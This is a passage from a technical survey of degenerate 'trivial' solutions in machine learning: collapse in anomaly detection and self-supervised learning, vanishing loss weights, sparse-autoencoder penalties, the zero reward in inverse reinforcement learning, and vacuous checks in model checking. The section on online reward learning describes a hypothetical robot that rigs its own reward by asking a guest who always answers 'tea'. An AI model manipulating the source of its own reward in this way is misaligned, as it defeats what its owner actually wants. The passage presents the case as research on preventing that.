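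### An anomaly detector that maps everything to one point

The clearest proofs of this problem concern anomaly detection, where a program learns from normal examples and flags those that look different. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced a detector called Deep SVDD. It trains a network φ to map normal examples close to a point c, the centre, by minimising

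(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + weight decay.

The anomaly score of a new example is the squared distance between its code and c. Training the network to map normal examples close to c is meant to make it learn what they have in common, so that unusual examples land further away. But a network that outputs c for every input makes the first term zero and also gives every anomaly a score of zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, because the method can be seen as shrinking a sphere around the codes.

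"Deep One-Class Classification" proves that several ordinary design choices allow the network to give every input the same output. If the optimiser can move the centre c, it can set all the weights to zero, which makes the output constant, and place c at that output. Both terms of the objective are then zero.

Fixing the centre c somewhere else is not enough if the network has bias terms. One layer can set its weights to zero and pass on only its bias, which the later layers turn into c. Suppose the network is φ(x) = wx + b, the centre is 2 and the normal examples are 1, 2 and 3. Then w = 0 and b = 2 give a perfect fit. Without b, the best weight is about 0.86, which leaves a mean squared distance of 0.57. An example of 10 is then mapped to 8.6, which is far from the centre, as it should be.

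Bounded activation functions, which level off at some maximum or minimum, can recreate a bias in a network whose bias terms have been removed. If one input feature is positive in every example, a large enough weight on it pushes a unit close to its limit for every example. The unit's output is then almost constant and acts as a bias for the next layer.

Ruff and colleagues therefore fixed c at the network's average output before training, removed all bias terms and used an unbounded activation function. They tested the detector on handwritten digits, treating each digit in turn as normal. On average, an anomaly scored higher than a normal example 94.8% of the time, compared with 91.3% for an older method without a neural network. Their proofs show that collapsed solutions exist but do not establish how often training would reach them.

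The restrictions have drawbacks. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) argues that networks without biases may learn worse features. It restores the biases and also trains the network to predict randomly assigned labels, which is impossible from a constant code. *DASVDD* (2021) adds a term for reconstructing the input so that the optimiser can safely move the centre, but the weight between the two terms is hard to choose. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls preventing constant codes a recurring question, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first weakness of Deep SVDD.

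### Contrast with other images

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR require a view's code to be closer to its partner's code than to those of other images. For one view, the loss is

−ln [ exp(S₊/α) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/α) ],

where S₊ is the cosine similarity between the view's code and its partner's, α is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, including the partner. If every code is the same, all the similarities are 1 and the fraction is one divided by the number of other views. A batch of 4,096 images has 8,191 other views, so a constant code has a loss of ln 8,191, or about 9.0. A program that picked the partner at random would do equally well.

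Contrastive training rules out the constant code, but it needs many other images for comparison, and its accuracy falls with smaller batches. It also doesn't control which differences between images the code captures. Crops from one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can match them by colour alone unless their colours are also distorted. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) reports that SimCLR's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 40.3% when cropping was the only alteration.

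### A predictor and a stopped gradient

Grill and colleagues wanted to avoid comparing images with one another. They began with a network with random weights, whose codes gave an accuracy of 1.4%. They then trained a second network to predict those codes, which could not collapse because they were fixed. The second network's own codes reached an accuracy of 18.8%.

Their method, BYOL, lets the target improve gradually. The target network's weights are a moving average of the trained network's weights. The trained network's code z passes through a small extra network, the predictor q, and the loss compares the result with the target's code z′ for the other view:

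2 − 2 cos(q(z), z′).

When computing the gradient, the program treats the target z′ as a constant, which is called a stop-gradient. The optimiser can then match the prediction to the target only by changing the prediction. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that a constant code still gives a perfect loss. However, the target's updates do not follow the gradient of this loss, so the procedure need not end at its minimum.

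Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the moving average but kept the stop-gradient. In their method, SimSiam, the same network encodes both views, and the loss is the negative cosine similarity between one view's prediction and the other's code, averaged over both directions. When they trained without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1 and the codes became constant.

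| Method | Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | complete | 72.5 |
| BYOL | no moving average | 0.3 |
| BYOL | no moving average, faster-learning predictor | 66.5 |
| BYOL | no predictor | 0.2 |
| SimSiam | complete | 67.7 |
| SimSiam | no stop-gradient | 0.1 |
| SimSiam | no predictor | 0.1 |
| SimSiam | random predictor, never trained | 1.5 |

(The BYOL runs lasted three times as many passes through the data, so the two methods' accuracies are not directly comparable.)

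An encoder can have low accuracy without having collapsed. When SimSiam's predictor was left untrained, for example, the loss stayed high because training never converged. Chen and He therefore also measured how much each entry of the code varied between images. The standard deviation is zero for a constant code and about 1/√d for codes spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, which is 0.022 for their 2,048 entries. With the complete method, it stayed near 0.022.

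Some researchers had credited batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch, with preventing collapse. Chen and He's results are evidence against this for SimSiam. When they removed batch normalisation from the layers after the main network, accuracy fell to 34.6%, but the model did not collapse. It did collapse when they kept batch normalisation and removed the stop-gradient.

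Without a predictor, SimSiam's stop-gradient only halves the gradient and doesn't change its direction. One half of the loss holds the second code fixed and the other half holds the first code fixed, so their gradients add up to half the gradient of the loss without stop-gradient.

### How the encoder avoids shrinking to zero

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explain these results using linear networks. A version with single numbers shows the main idea. Suppose the input has variance 1 and each view adds independent noise of variance σ². The encoder multiplies a view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. Without a stop-gradient, the expected squared error, halved, is

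½w² [(p − 1)² + σ²(1 + p²)].

This has the same form as the disagreement between two noisy sensors, with w as the gain, so its only minimum is at w = 0. Tian and colleagues prove the corresponding result for weight matrices under a mild condition.

With a stop-gradient, gradient flow changes the two weights at the rates

dw/dt = wp[1 − (1 + σ²)p] and dp/dt = αw²[1 − (1 + σ²)p],

where α is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's. The encoder's weight now grows in size whenever p is between zero and 1/(1 + σ²), the value that the predictor moves towards. If there is no predictor, p is fixed at 1 and the first rate becomes −σ²w. The encoder then shrinks to zero even with a stop-gradient, as it did in the experiments.

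The starting point still matters. Gradient flow conserves w² − p²/α, much as it conserved g² − e² in the two-sensor example. Suppose σ² = 1, so the predictor moves towards 0.5, and the search starts at p = 1 and w² = 0.5. Both weights shrink. If α = 1, w reaches zero while p is still 0.71. If α = 10, the predictor reaches 0.5 before w reaches zero, and w² ends at 0.425. This fits the BYOL result that a faster predictor made the moving average unnecessary.

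A predictor can also learn too fast. If p starts near zero, w² grows by only 0.25/α before learning stops. When Tian and colleagues replaced the predictor with its estimated optimum at every step, accuracy on STL-10, a smaller set of images, was about 41%, compared with 74–75% for a linear predictor trained in the ordinary way.

Weight decay makes zero stable, as it did for the saddle at w = θ = 0 in the reconstruction example. With σ² = 1, α = 1 and no moving average, collapse is unavoidable if the decay rate exceeds 0.125. At a rate of 0.1, once decay has brought w² and p² into balance, any p below 0.14 falls to zero. But a small amount of decay helps by gradually removing the effect of an unbalanced start. On STL-10, it raised BYOL's accuracy from 70.6% to 74.5%.

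The theory assumes linear networks, evenly spread data and a symmetric predictor, so Tian and colleagues tested it on real networks. They used it to calculate the predictor's weights directly from the codes instead of training them. This gave 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer one. The calculated predictor works in practice, but this does not prove that the usual one works for the same reason.

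*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) argues instead that part of the gradient prevents collapse by counteracting the component that all the codes share. *Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) reports that BYOL can recover from a bad start. With a linear predictor that initially left the codes unchanged, the codes bunched together for 10 to 20 passes through the data and then spread out again.

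### Explicit rewards for variation

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, penalise collapse directly. Their method adds two terms to the squared distance between views, both calculated over a batch of codes with d entries:

- variance: (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + 0.0001))
- covariance: (1/d) Σ Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)², summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The full loss is 25 times the squared distance between the two views' codes, plus 25 times each view's variance term, plus each view's covariance term. For a constant code, the distance and covariance terms are zero, but each variance term is 0.99, so the loss is 49.5 instead of zero.

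The square root matters because the gradient of the variance itself is proportional to how far the codes deviate from their average, so it would shrink as the codes bunched together, when the encoder most needs a strong gradient. The gradient of the square root stays about the same size until the deviations fall to around 0.01.

The covariance term rules out a different shortcut, in which an encoder computes one number that varies between images and copies it into every entry. This would satisfy the variance term, but with 8,192 copies of variance 1, the covariance term would be 8,191.

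VICReg reached 73.2% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, 71.3% for SimSiam and 74.3% for BYOL. It needs no predictor, stop-gradient or moving average. The two views can also go through different networks, so the method can pair different kinds of data, such as images and text.

### Codes that vary in too few directions

The copied number is an extreme case of partial collapse, also called dimensional collapse, in which the codes differ between images but only along a few of the available directions. Input features that would affect only the missing directions don't change the code. A method that rules out a constant code can still allow partial collapse, because codes that vary along even one direction are not constant.

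In the analysis by Tian and colleagues, each direction has its own encoder strength and predictor weight, so some directions can grow while others shrink to zero. They observed this when training BYOL on STL-10. When they calculated a predictor that ignored the weakest directions, accuracy was very poor, but alternating this calculation with ordinary training steps restored it.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts one view's code from another's. It addresses both kinds of collapse by specifying the whole distribution of the codes, a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this distribution minimises the worst-case error on later tasks.

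A term called SIGReg enforces the distribution. It picks K random directions, projects the batch of codes onto each, and compares the results with a standard bell curve:

(1/K) Σₖ ∫ ω(t) |φₖ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt.

Here φₖ is the characteristic function of the projected codes, e^(−t²/2) is the characteristic function of the bell curve, and ω is a weighting function. A characteristic function encodes a distribution. If every code is zero, φₖ(t) is 1 for every t, so the term is positive. If the projections match the bell curve in every direction, the codes have the required distribution. Balestriero and LeCun tested LeJEPA on more than 60 network designs, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and concluded that it eliminates collapse "by design".

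Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg can miss partial collapse. They restricted batches of 256 codes to a subset of their 64 dimensions and adjusted the codes to minimise SIGReg. A test based on SIGReg accepted every batch that used 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used 32.

The reason is that SIGReg tests a finite sample of codes. If codes fill only r of d dimensions but have the right total variance, their variance differs from one random direction to another. The size of this variation is 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), or 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. But even with perfect codes, the variance measured from 256 samples fluctuates by about 2/256, or 0.008, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. Using more directions does not help, because neither figure depends on the number of directions. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 reduced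 the fluctuation to 0.002, and SIGReg then rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

Das and Chaudhari's replacement, PolarReg, measures the lengths of the codes and the angles between all pairs. With 64 dimensions, the average squared cosine between two codes should be about 0.0156. In a batch of 256 codes that use only 48 of them, it is at least 0.0170, a difference well above the random fluctuations of about 0.0001. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, PolarReg raised accuracy from 78.9% to 82.4%.

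However, codes that use fewer dimensions are not always worse. *UR-JEPA* (Le, 2026) argues that natural images vary in relatively few ways, so their codes should too, and its method aims for a chosen number of dimensions. When 32 dimensions were available, the variance dropped by a factor of at least 10,000 after the first 20 to 25 directions. The method's accuracy was 91.4% on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, 0.8 points above LeJEPA's, and similar to LeJEPA's on three other datasets. As with zero weights in a regression, an empty direction is a failure only if a later task needs information it could have carried.

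Le also found that LeJEPA's codes were spread fairly evenly, with the largest variance at most 3.6 times the smallest. Das and Chaudhari, by contrast, found that LeJEPA's codes effectively used far fewer dimensions than were available. The number of available dimensions may explain part of the difference, since SIGReg detects a given fraction of missing dimensions more easily when the codes have fewer dimensions overall.

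### Point masses and joint likelihoods

In terms of distributions, a constant code is a point mass, because all the probability sits at one point. Le notes that the prediction error of a JEPA allows this solution if nothing else is added. Some of the terms that researchers add to prevent collapse also allow it when used alone, as their formulas show:

| Term | Value when every code is zero | Excludes a point mass |
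|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, with no predictor | 0 | no |
| VICReg covariance | 0 | no |
| VICReg variance | 0.99 | yes |
| SIGReg | positive | yes |
| UR-JEPA, density equal at every code | 0 | no |
| UR-JEPA, density equal at every scale | positive | yes |

The last two terms use a local density, which is the number of codes within roughly a distance r of a given code, divided by rⁿ, where n is the intended number of dimensions. If all the codes coincide, the density is the same at every code, so the first of these terms is zero. But the count no longer depends on r, so the density falls by a factor of 2ⁿ each time r doubles, and the other term penalises this. The penalty works only if the values of r are fixed, because neither term would change if r shrank in proportion to the distances between codes.

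Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, replaces prediction with a model of the joint probability of two codes, c for the context and t for the target. The negative log-likelihood splits into two parts:

−ln p(c, t) = −ln p(t | c) − ln p(c).

The first part of the loss measures how well the context predicts the target, as in a JEPA. The second part constrains the distribution of the context codes. For a Gaussian with covariance Σ, the total loss for the combined code z is, up to a constant, ½ ln det Σ + ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z. Huang intends the determinant, which measures the volume the codes occupy, to prevent collapse without the need for a stop-gradient or moving average.

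This fails if the program calculates Σ from the same batch it scores. The second term then averages to half the number of entries in z, whatever the codes are, so it no longer draws matching views together. Huang calls this the Mahalanobis Trace Trap.

A small example shows what the determinant does in that case. If c and t are single numbers with variance v and correlation ρ, the remaining cost is

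ln v + ½ ln(1 − ρ²).

The loss falls as the views become more correlated, but also falls without limit as the variance v approaches zero. Shrinking v from 1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as raising the correlation from 0 to 0.99995. Reversing the sign of the loss would reward larger codes, but also uncorrelated views. Fixing Σ in advance would again draw the views' codes together, but codes gathered at the centre of the bell curve would score best because the curve is highest there.

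Huang's remedies include learned prototypes, which model the codes as several clusters, and a memory bank of earlier codes. Huang also shows that contrastive learning is a limiting case of this approach, in which each stored code acts as its own cluster.

Researchers often combine several safeguards against constant outputs. For their hand-tracking model, Yang and colleagues used a moving-average target, a stop-gradient, variance and covariance terms, and reconstruction of the original signal. Adding reconstruction reduced the tracking error by 4.6% to 8.4%, depending on whether the test involved new users, new types of movement or both.

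## Penalties, loss weights and rewards that switch themselves off

VICReg multiplies its three terms by 25, 25 and 1, weights that its designers fixed before training. Finding good weights by hand is slow because each trial takes a full training run, so it is tempting to let the optimiser adjust them along with everything else. Suppose the objective is

w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + …,

where θ stands for the model's parameters and no weight or loss can be negative. The total is lowest when every weight is zero, and θ is then inert. The two-sensor example already had this form, since the factor g² in D is a weight on the squared drift error.

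Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained one network to label objects in street scenes and estimate their distance. They warn that weights learned in a plain weighted sum quickly converge to zero. Writing each weight as an exponential, e^μ, keeps it positive but does not stop it shrinking. Sakaridis (2025) points out in *You Only Train Once* that the derivative with respect to μ is e^μ·L, where L is the task's loss. This is positive, so every step lowers every weight. With a constant loss of 0.5, gradient flow takes a weight from 1 to about 0.02 by time 100. The weight never reaches zero, but the gradient that trains the model shrinks in proportion to it.

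### Settings that need held-out data

A regularisation strength is the weight on a penalty such as weight decay. Suppose a model has one coefficient, β, and its training objective is (β − 1.4)² + λβ². The best coefficient is 1.4/(1 + λ). Raising λ worsens the fit to the training data and raises the whole objective, so an optimiser that could adjust λ would set it to zero. But noise may have inflated the estimate of 1.4. If new data fit best at β = 1, then λ = 0.4 is the right strength, but finding this out requires data that were not used in the fit. If the new data instead fit best at β = 1.5, the best λ would be zero, and this would be evidence that the penalty does not help.

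The same holds for auxiliary tasks, which designers add to help a network learn a main task. Suppose training has already minimised the main loss, and the designers then give an auxiliary task a small weight. The parameters shift slightly, but this cannot lower the main training loss, which was already at its minimum, so tuning the weight on the training data never favours a positive value. The held-out loss is usually not at its minimum there, so the same shift may reduce it.

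In *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* (2020), Navon, Achituve and colleagues tuned the loss weights on a small set of held-out examples, sometimes as few as 20. When they tuned the weights on the training data instead, the method reduced to training on the main task alone and did much worse on new data. In another test, they added 100 increasingly noisy copies of the main task as auxiliary tasks, and the weights tuned on held-out data reflected the noise levels.

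Tuning many settings can also overfit the held-out data. *Efficient hyperparameter optimization by way of PAC-Bayes bound minimization* (2020) describes an experiment in which every parameter of an image classifier had its own weight decay. These settings, more than 12 million in all, were tuned on 50 held-out images. Accuracy on those images reached at least 98%, but accuracy on other images was substantially lower.

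Some settings leave the training loss flat. Augerino, from *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020), learns how far to rotate images before classifying them. In one test, the training loss barely changed for rotations within the range the data supported and rose sharply beyond it. Augerino therefore adds a term that favours wider rotations. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) found that Augerino's success depended on the strength of this term and on how the program stored the range. When the program stored the reciprocal of the range, Augerino no longer learned the correct range.

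Another option is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the model's allowed parameter values instead of taken at the best one. Similar averaging avoided the no-blur solution in deblurring. *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning* (Schwöbel and Ober, 2021) used the marginal likelihood to tune invariances without held-out data, averaging over only the last layer because the full calculation is hard for neural networks. This had some success on standard benchmarks and a medical dataset but failed on CIFAR-10, which needed a more complex network.

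### Weights that follow the size of the loss

Kendall and colleagues prevent the weights from vanishing by deriving them from a model of noise. If a task's errors follow a bell curve of width σ, the negative log-likelihood for a mean squared error of L is, up to a constant,

L/(2σ²) + ln σ.

The first term is the loss weighted by 1/(2σ²). Minimising it alone would make σ grow without limit. The second term is there because a wider bell curve is lower, which makes small errors less probable. The derivative with respect to σ is −L/σ³ + 1/σ, which is zero when σ² = L. A loss of 4 therefore gets a weight of 1/8, and a loss of 0.01 gets a weight of 50.

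Substituting σ² = L gives ½ + ½ ln L for each task. If a designer multiplies one loss by 10 to give that task priority, the total rises by ½ ln 10 and the network's gradients do not change. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) derives this invariance, which means that a weight set by hand has no effect. The invariance is exact only when σ is at its optimum. In *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024), Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues found that learned weights took about 100 of 400 passes through the data to recover from a poor starting value.

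For two tasks the network minimises ½ ln(L₁L₂), which again contains a product. If L₁ approaches zero, the total falls without limit whatever L₂ is, and the weight on the first task grows without limit. Kirchdorfer and colleagues observed something close to this in a network trained to recognise 40 facial attributes. The training losses of most tasks fell almost to zero, and a few tasks received much of the weight. For baldness, the loss on new images was lowest at the fifth pass and then rose. The average error on new images was 9.26%, compared with 9.00% for equal weights. Their method converts 1/L into weights that add up to 1 and limits how unequal those weights can be, which reduced the error to 8.95%.

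*Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018) replaces the logarithm with ln(1 + σ²), which cannot be negative, so the total cannot fall below zero. A loss of 0.01 then gets a weight of about 6.8 instead of 50. A task with a persistently large loss gets a large σ, which can also make its weight too small. *Taming the Loss Landscape of PINNs with Noisy Feynman-Kac Supervision* (2026) combines three losses for solving equations, one of them very noisy, and keeps each σ within fixed limits so that the optimiser cannot effectively ignore a loss.

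Requiring the weights to add up to 1 prevents them from all being zero, but all except one still can be. With losses of 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted total is lowest when the first loss has all the weight. Sakaridis uses weights of this kind and adds one term that favours equal weights and another that limits their size. In a depth-estimation network with one main and two auxiliary losses, training from five sets of starting weights led to two outcomes. With larger starting weights, both auxiliary losses kept a weight of about 0.31. With smaller ones, the weight of one auxiliary loss fell almost to zero. Each outcome did better on one of two new datasets, so the near-zero weight was not clearly a failure.

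With the added terms ten times stronger, 71.1% of depth estimates on new data were close to the truth, compared with 70.4% for the best of nine hand-set combinations. In a second network, which labels street scenes, the main loss ended with a weight of 0.04. The other 0.96 went to a loss that penalises differences between the features of an image and those of an altered copy. Constant features would reduce that loss to zero. The network still scored 45.3% on new images, compared with 44.5% for the best hand-set weights, so its features had not collapsed.

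Learned weights may not be worth the risk. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, by Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, found that none of several more complex methods consistently beat a plain sum of losses. Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that the choice of weights mattered more in a small network than in larger ones. On one dataset of indoor scenes, the best and worst weighting methods differed by 13 percentage points in the small network and by about 3 in two larger ones.

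### Sparse autoencoders

A penalty can also fade when its weight is fixed, if the optimiser can rescale what it measures. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split the internal activity of a language model into parts that they can interpret. The encoder turns a vector of activity x into a long list of activations fᵢ, none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each activation by a direction dᵢ and adds up the results to reconstruct x. The basic objective is

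‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The designers want few activations to be nonzero. The number of nonzero activations changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, so the penalty uses the sum of the activations as a proxy. But the reconstruction depends only on the products fᵢdᵢ. Suppose two activations are nonzero, with values 3 and 1, and λ = 0.1. The penalty is 0.4. Dividing both activations by 1,000 and multiplying their directions by 1,000 reduces the penalty to 0.0004, with the same reconstruction and the same two activations nonzero.

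The optimiser can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, although the reconstruction would fail at exactly zero. Increasing λ has little effect, because further rescaling offsets it. The total loss falls throughout, so a plot of it misleadingly suggests that training is working.

The usual fix is to hold every direction at length 1, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) does. A later version from Anthropic (2024) lets the lengths vary but changes the penalty to λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Both versions still make the activations too small, for the same reason soft-thresholding does. With one direction of length 1 and λ = 0.1, a component of size 3 gets an activation of 2.95. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) avoids this by removing the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations.

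### Weights that only choose between extremes

Adjusting a hand-set loss weight sometimes does almost nothing. Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, trace this to the shape of the curve of best available trade-offs between two losses, which shows how low one loss can go for each value of the other. They call the curve convex if it bulges towards the origin, where both losses are zero, and concave if it bulges away.

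Take the losses L₁ = cos θ and L₂ = sin θ, where the optimiser can choose any θ from 0° to 90°. The possible pairs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. The weighted sum is

cos θ + α sin θ.

The weighted sum cos θ + α sin θ has zero derivative where tan θ = α, but its second derivative there is negative, so this point is a maximum and the minimum must be at one end. The sum is 1 at θ = 0° and α at θ = 90°, so the minimum is at 90° when α is below 1 and at 0° when α is above 1. The losses 1 − sin θ and 1 − cos θ form a quarter circle that curves the opposite way, and their weighted sum has its minimum where tan θ = 1/α.

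| α | Concave curve: L₁, L₂ | Convex curve: L₁, L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.11, 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0, 1 | 0.26, 0.33 |
| 1.1 | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.26 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.11 |

On the concave curve, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 gives the same model. With gradient descent, the result also depends on the starting point, because the search moves downhill from whichever side of the maximum it starts on. At α = 0.5 the maximum is at 26.6°, so a search that starts at 20° ends at 0° with a total of 1, even though the total at 90° is only 0.5. Lowering α to 0.3 moves the maximum to 16.7° and sends the same search to 90°. Real trade-off curves often have both convex and concave stretches, so a small change in a weight can cause a sudden jump. Degrave and Korshunova note that designers rarely plot the two losses against each other, which would reveal the jumps.

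A constraint can reach the points in between. If the designers require sin θ = 0.6, the other loss is 0.8. A program can enforce this by minimising

cos θ + μ(sin θ − 0.6) + 1.5(sin θ − 0.6)²

over θ while raising μ whenever sin θ exceeds 0.6 and lowering it whenever sin θ falls short. The solution has μ = 0.75, and the squared term turns what would otherwise be a maximum there into a minimum. Degrave and Korshunova recommend a method of this type, which dates from 1988.

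The weight μ cannot fall to zero while sin θ is too large, because the program then raises it. *Training Data Subset Selection for Regression with Controlled Generalization Error* (2021) uses the same principle to choose training examples. If the optimiser minimised over the weight between training and validation error, it could reduce one without regard to the other. The method instead maximises over the weights on validation error, which keeps that error from rising far above a chosen limit.

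### The zero reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible, and its policy is its rule for choosing them. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A natural measure of fit is regret, the best total reward that any policy could collect minus what the expert's policy collects. Multiplying the reward by a constant multiplies the regret by the same constant, so the scale of the reward acts like the gain g. At a scale of zero, every policy collects zero reward, so the expert's policy is optimal and its regret is zero whatever the expert does.

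Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution to the inverse problem, even though training a machine on it would not favour the expert's behaviour over any other. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the zero reward satisfies the constraints for every environment and every policy, so no single experiment can rule it out.

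Suppose a commuter can take a river road or a hill road, and always takes the river road. This choice is optimal if the river road's reward is equal to or higher than the hill road's. Margin methods choose the reward with the largest gap between the expert's choice and the alternatives. They also need to limit the reward's size, since doubling the reward doubles the gap. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the river road gets 1 and the hill road −1. Ng and Russell maximised the gap between the expert's action and the next best one. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) instead maximises the gap between the expert and a poor policy, such as choosing at random. The zero reward has a gap of zero in both versions.

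Suppose the commuter takes the river road on 90 mornings out of 100 and the hill road on the other 10. If every choice must be optimal, the two roads must be equally good, so the trivial explanation is the only exact one. Maximum-entropy methods allow for imperfect choices by assuming that the probability of a choice is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. A 90:10 split then implies a difference in reward of ln 9, or about 2.2. The zero reward predicts a 50:50 split, which lowers the average log-probability of the observed choices from −0.33 to −0.69. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the principle as choosing the least informative solution that fits the observations. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to other penalties on the policy that also exclude constant rewards.

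Maximum entropy can fail in the opposite way, with an estimate that grows without limit, much as learned task weights do when a loss approaches zero. If the commuter never takes the hill road, a larger difference in reward always fits the commuter's choices better, so the estimated difference keeps growing unless the designers restrict it.

Excluding the zero reward does not identify the true one either. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives all the rewards that produce a policy π under maximum entropy:

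r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)].

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount on future reward. (In the full formula, π and ν can also change over time.) The function ν is arbitrary, so its value at each state can be chosen freely. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) illustrates this with an example of ten states and five actions. The fitted reward reproduced the optimal policy but differed from the true reward, even though the environment and that policy were fully known. Observing the same agent under a second discount factor can help, because the formula depends on γ and a wrong reward that fits at one value will usually fail at another.

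### Agents that influence the reward they learn

In the examples so far, the expert's behaviour is fixed before learning begins. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward while acting on it, so its actions can affect what it learns.

Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether its owner wants tea or cleaning, and gives each a probability of 50%. Making tea is worth 10 if the owner wants tea and 0 otherwise. Cleaning is worth 4 if the owner wants cleaning and 0 otherwise. The robot can ask the owner, or a guest who always answers "tea", and asking either costs 1. A badly designed learning rule accepts whatever answer the robot gets. The robot scores each plan by the reward it expects to have learned by the end:

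| Plan | Expected score | Value if the owner wants tea | Value if the owner wants cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner, then obey | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Ask the guest, then make tea | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Make tea without asking | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The robot asks the guest, even though making tea without asking would earn 1 more reward whatever the owner wants. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can choose a plan that is worse under every reward function it considers. The probabilities of the two rewards weight the two objectives, and the robot can set the weight on cleaning to zero by asking the guest.

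They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function. The rule in the example is riggable, because asking the guest changes the expected reward function from an even mixture to tea alone. If the rule ignored the guest's answer, asking the guest would score 4 and the robot would ask the owner.

A stronger condition, uninfluenceability, requires the agent to learn its reward only from facts about the environment that its actions cannot change, such as what the owner already wants. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough. But a process can meet both conditions without teaching the agent anything about what the owner wants. A robot that chose between tea and cleaning by tossing a fair coin would be unriggable. In a rich enough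 set of environments it would also be uninfluenceable, because how the coin will land counts as a fact about the environment.

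## Empty outputs that pass a checker

Most of the objectives so far have been numbers to minimise or maximise. A checker that returns only "pass" or "fail" can also accept trivial solutions, often because its requirement never applies to them.

Model checking is a way of verifying designs such as circuits and communication protocols. Engineers describe the design as a set of states with possible moves between them, and write requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A program then searches the states for a violation. A typical requirement is that every request is eventually followed by a grant:

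always (request → eventually grant).

A statement of the form "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the amount of violation is

p(1 − q).

If no request ever arrives, p is always 0 and the requirement holds, even if the system cannot issue a grant. Logicians say the requirement holds vacuously. Here p acts as a multiplier, like the gain g in the two-sensor example, so while p is 0, the value of q does not affect whether the requirement holds.

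When a requirement fails, a model checker produces a counterexample. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* points out that most tools report nothing further when the requirement holds, so engineers may not notice when it holds for the wrong reason. The paper lists 1997 work by Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh as an early method for detecting vacuity. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking has since become a standard step in commercial model checkers.

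*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) defines vacuity in a way that closely resembles the definition of an inert parameter. A requirement is vacuous in one of its parts, for a given system, if it stays true when that part is replaced with any other formula. If the part occurs only once, a single replacement is enough to check this. In the example, engineers replace "eventually grant" with "false", the hardest formula to satisfy. The requirement then holds only if no request ever arrives, and if the system still satisfies it, the system's grants made no difference. When the part occurs several times, checking can be much harder. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip security, notes that the problem is co-NP-complete in one common logic, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

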